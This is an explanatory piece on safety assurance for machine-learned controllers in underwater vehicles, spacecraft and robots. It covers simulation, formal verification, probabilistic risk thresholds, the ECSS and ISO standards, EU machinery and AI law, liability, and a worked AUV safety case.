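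Simulation is often more useful for finding failures than for counting successful runs. ECSS describes subset simulation, which searches for rare failures in stages. To estimate how often an AUV hits the seabed, the computer might first select the tenth of runs that pass closest to the bottom. It then starts new runs from those situations, keeps the closest tenth, and repeats the process. If the runs reach the seabed after four such stages, the estimated chance of a collision is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. This may take a few thousand runs instead of tens of thousands, but the estimate still depends on the simulator's accuracy.

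### Proving bounds on a small network

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a region, whereas testing checks only selected inputs. An engineer specifies the region, such as all height errors between −1 and 1 metre, and a limit on the output. A verification tool then tries to prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the region.

Suppose a tiny network sets a thruster's effort $u$ from the height error $e$. It has two units:

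$$a = \max(0, e), \qquad b = \max(0, -e), \qquad u = a + b$$

The engineer wants to prove that $u$ never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so this method can only show that $u$ lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. $u$ never actually exceeds 1, because $a$ and $b$ can't both be positive, but the method doesn't account for this.

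Splitting the region at zero solves the problem, because one unit is always zero in each half, so $u$ is at most 1. But this network has only one input. Halving the range of every input once would give about 550 billion regions for a network with 39 inputs. Better tools split only where necessary, though the worst-case computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

#### From the network to the vehicle

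A limit on the thruster command does not by itself keep a vehicle off the seabed. The engineer also has to prove something about the closed loop, in which each command changes the next input. Suppose a tool has proved that, for errors of up to 1 metre, a network removes half the error every second, give or take 5 centimetres. If moving water pushes the vehicle up or down by at most 10 centimetres a second, then

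$$|e_{t+1}| \leq 0.5\,|e_t| + 0.05 + 0.10$$

An error of 1 metre shrinks to at most 65 centimetres, then 48, and eventually to about 30. The vehicle never leaves the region the tool checked, so the proof covers a dive of any length.

If the water can push the vehicle by 60 centimetres a second, the error can grow from 1 metre to 1.15 metres. The vehicle has then left the region. Although the mathematics is still correct, the proof no longer applies because its assumptions about the sea were wrong.

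#### Current results

In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used the tool Reluplex to check prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 units. Reluplex proved that several safety rules held, and it also found an input that made one network break a rule. Ordinary testing could easily have missed that input. Newer tools have proved properties of image networks with millions of weights, but the proofs usually cover only tiny changes to a single picture.

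For space systems, ECSS warns that these methods become difficult to apply even to fairly simple networks, and that verification can take more computing power than training did. It recommends confirming the results by sampling. Proving limits on the outputs of a small controller like LeLaR is probably realistic, at least over narrow ranges of input. A vision-language-action model is much harder to verify because of its size, and because nobody knows how to write down the set of all images that show a coral.

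### Is a probability good enough?

He and colleagues argue that engineers should stop aiming for proof that a robot is safe in every situation, at least for complex robots in varied surroundings. They propose proving that the average risk is below a threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[ f(s) \right] < \theta$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $P$ describes how often each situation occurs, $f(s)$ is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta$ is the highest acceptable failure rate. The $3/n$ rule is the simplest proof of this kind.

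The case for setting a threshold of acceptable risk is largely practical. Proving that a robot is safe in every situation takes too much computing and often requires assumptions so cautious that the result is of little use. Ordinary testing is feasible, but without a proven bound on risk it gives no clear basis for deciding when a robot is ready. A threshold provides that basis, and developers can lower it as the robot improves. People already accept such thresholds for other machines, such as aircraft.

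The weak point is $P$, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation will occur. Suppose an AUV fails on 1 in 10,000 dives in a weak current and 1 in 20 in a strong one. If 1 dive in 1,000 meets a strong current, the average failure rate is 1.5 in 10,000. If 1 dive in 10 does, the same controller's average failure rate is 51 in 10,000, which is 34 times as high.

He and colleagues recognise a related problem in methods that use a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model leaves out rare cases, the proof can be wrong, but widening it to cover them may make the bound too high to be useful. They would rather represent the surroundings statistically, with help from generative AI. That may work well for city streets, where cars have recorded enormous amounts of data, but it is much less promising under an ice shelf, where there are few observations to learn from.

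The average failure rate can also be low even if the robot almost always fails in certain situations. This matters less to the owner of 10,000 delivery robots than to a team with a single probe, because the probe will meet only one sequence of situations. A separate guarantee for each condition would be more useful to that team. For example, if the AUV has failed in 1 of 20 dives in strong currents, the operators can measure the current before launch and postpone the dive if the current is strong.

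### What the standards cover

#### The ECSS handbook

The handbook that ECSS published in November 2024 gives European space projects non-binding guidance. It covers three of the four ECSS software categories and excludes category A, which is software whose failure could kill people or cause another catastrophe and for which no other safeguard exists.

If a probe's learned attitude controller had no backup and its failure would cause the loss of the probe, the controller would be in category B. Adding a hardware or software backup would move it to category C, but a software backup would itself have to meet the requirements of category B. The strictest requirements therefore move from the network to the backup, which is easier to check.

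ECSS recommends that developers ask what would happen if each function did not run, ran wrongly or ran at the wrong time. They should also ask what would happen if inputs were missing, incorrect or out of range. An old height repeated by an AUV's sonar would count as an incorrect input. If a failure could end the mission, developers should consider safeguards, which can include a safety cage like InnoCube's. The advice on building one includes "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because two learned models may fail for the same reason.

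ECSS suggests testing with unfamiliar inputs, added noise, deliberately misleading inputs and the most dangerous operating conditions. Developers should repeat the tests after compressing a model to fit the on-board computer. ECSS does not specify how many trials are enough and describes this as a subject of current research.

Under one rule of thumb in the handbook, a classifier counts as very good if its F1 score is above 0.9. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds. The rule needs care because a rock detector could score 0.9 and still miss one rock in ten. ECSS adds that the acceptable score depends on how critical the application is.

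The handbook concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. LeLaR used reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The handbook defines this method, but much of its advice on training concerns the quality of a fixed dataset, whereas such a controller generates its own data in a simulator. Reviewers would need to check the simulator and the reward as carefully as they would check a dataset. Checking labels would not reveal, for example, a reward that allowed jerky wheel commands. The advice on failure analysis and safety cages still applies, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings.

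#### ISO 20682 for underwater vehicles

ISO published its standard on the risk and reliability of autonomous underwater vehicles in February 2026. It covers sensors, communication devices and other parts that affect what ISO calls the vehicle's "digital mission". It also covers simulation, fault trees (diagrams of how small faults combine into large ones) and safety cases.

The standard excludes underwater gliders, batteries and electric motors, and assumes that batteries and motors work within their safe range. That is a large omission because, as ISO notes, a vehicle can't move if its power runs out or fails. An owner who follows the standard still needs separate evidence about the power supply.

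The standard defines a system's effectiveness as a product:

$$P(E) = P(A) \cdot P(D) \cdot P(C)$$

$P(A)$ is availability, the chance that the vehicle is ready when needed. $P(D)$ is dependability, which one can read as the chance that it keeps working once under way, and $P(C)$ is capability, the chance that a working vehicle does the job. Two invented vehicles show what the formula leaves out:

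| Vehicle | Available | Dependable | Capable | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68.4% |
| South | 80% | 95% | 90% | 68.4% |

The formula rates North and South as equally effective, but in 100 planned missions North breaks down after launch 9.5 times on average and South only 4 times. South more often stays on the ship, where a fault does little harm, so it is the safer choice for a survey under ice.

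Multiplying the three factors is also exact only if they are independent, or if the team measures each one only on missions where the earlier ones succeeded. If the team measures them separately, North's true effectiveness could be from 65% to 80%, depending on whether its problems tend to occur on the same missions.

ISO gives an example of where such figures come from. For the control planes of an AUV called Explorer, it puts the chance of correct movement at 97.9%, of no movement at 2% and of wrong movement at 0.1%. The analyst chose 2% because it seemed reasonable, partly because squid and kelp have sometimes blocked the planes. If a vehicle needs four such planes and they fail independently, the chance that all four work is 92%. A learned controller that commands the wrong angle would add to the 0.1%. Showing that it adds less than another 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without such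 an error.

#### ISO/IEC work on functional safety

Functional safety concerns the parts of a system that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone opens its cage. The main general standard, IEC 61508, predates modern machine learning. According to Barker and colleagues, its writers mainly had predictable systems with well-understood hazards in mind.

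ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance on using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect against an AI controller, and using AI to design safety functions. Barker and colleagues explain that it sorts AI by its role and by how well existing methods can assure its safety. A rule-based expert system can meet existing standards as it is, while a learned perception system needs additional methods.

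The evidence a learned policy needs depends on its role. If the policy is the only thing that keeps an AUV off the seabed, it is the safety function and needs the strongest evidence. If a hand-written monitor keeps the AUV off the seabed, the policy can affect safety only indirectly, and most of the evidence needs to be about the monitor.

A technical report contains no requirements. A specification with the same title, TS 22440, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer that needs to certify a robot now has to work mostly with the older standards and the 2024 report.

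### What the law requires

#### Robots in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, robots sold in the EU will come under a new Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This clearly covers a detector that stops a robot arm near a person and keeps learning after its sale, but it is less obvious whether it covers a detector with frozen weights.

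In July 2026, the European Union removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI, which would have added a second set of duties for many of the same robots. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should not normally need separate assessments under the two laws.

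| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply to robots for up to 18 months before its detailed AI requirements exist. Its general health and safety requirements apply throughout, and EUROGIP notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

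The law also defines a "safety component" more narrowly than before. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. A model that shortens a robot's route through a warehouse might qualify for this exception, but only if something else reliably stops the robot before it hits a person.

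These rules protect people near machines but do little to help a team avoid losing its own probe or AUV. The Machinery Regulation also exempts seagoing vessels.

#### Who answers for damage

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that highly autonomous machines need new liability rules, because it can be unclear whether the user, the maker or somebody else is to blame. A revised EU directive on product liability already provides part of the answer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective robot can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the owner of a research AUV would have to rely on a contract or insurance.

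States bear the first responsibility for objects in orbit. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the launch site must compensate for any damage the object does on the Earth's surface, even if no one was at fault. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars after one of its satellites scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978.

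When two spacecraft collide, the Liability Convention requires proof of fault but does not define fault. A state whose satellite was hit by one with a learned controller would probably have to show that somebody acted carelessly, for example by deploying the controller without adequate tests. The controller's safety case could be evidence for either side. It would help the state making the claim if it listed the danger and the team ignored that danger.

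No comparable treaty covers AUVs. National law usually decides who pays for damage, and countries differ on whether an AUV counts as a ship. That affects the collision rules and compensation limits that apply. A ship's owner normally pays only for damage caused by fault. Barker and colleagues expect a mandatory international code for autonomous surface ships by 2032, but AUVs are a different kind of vehicle. For now, an operator can reduce the uncertainty by settling responsibility in contracts with the ship's owner, the manufacturer and the insurer before launch.

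### A short safety case for an AUV survey

Suppose a team wants to photograph a reef with an AUV. A learned policy holds the vehicle five metres above the bottom, and a hand-written monitor takes over at three metres and makes it climb. The team claims that the chance of hitting the reef is below 1% per dive. With invented test results, the argument might look like this:

1. The dive stays within the operating conditions: open water, a depth of at most 100 metres, a current of at most half a metre a second, and no wrecks or nets. The team measures the current before launch and uses a recent sonar chart.
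2. The policy seldom needs rescuing. In 60 sea dives over flat sand, the monitor intervened once in each of 3 dives, which gives an upper bound of 12% per dive.
3. The monitor and the backup controller nearly always succeed. The team caused 100 faults on purpose, and the vehicle recovered every time, which gives an upper bound of 3% for a failed recovery.
4. The vehicle has time to recover. At its fastest permitted descent of 20 centimetres a second, it takes 15 seconds to sink three metres, and in tests it began to climb within five.
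5. A loss of power does not drop the vehicle on the reef. The team weighs it in seawater before each dive to confirm that it floats.

Multiplying the two upper bounds gives at most a 0.4% chance of hitting the reef, well under the limit. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

The third step is the weakest because the team chose which 100 faults to test. Suppose one real emergency in five has a cause that nobody thought to test, and the vehicle recovers from only half of those emergencies. The chance of a failed recovery then rises from 3% to about 12%, and the chance of hitting the reef rises to 1.5%, so the claim no longer holds. More tests with the same 100 faults would not show how the vehicle handles the untested causes.

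An independent height measurement, from a pressure sensor and the chart, would help more because the monitor could compare it with the sonar height and detect some sonar errors that nobody had predicted. The team should also investigate every intervention at sea and suspend the surveys if the cause is missing from its list of faults. If the next dives are also over sand, the team can observe more of these unplanned emergencies where a failed recovery would do little damage.
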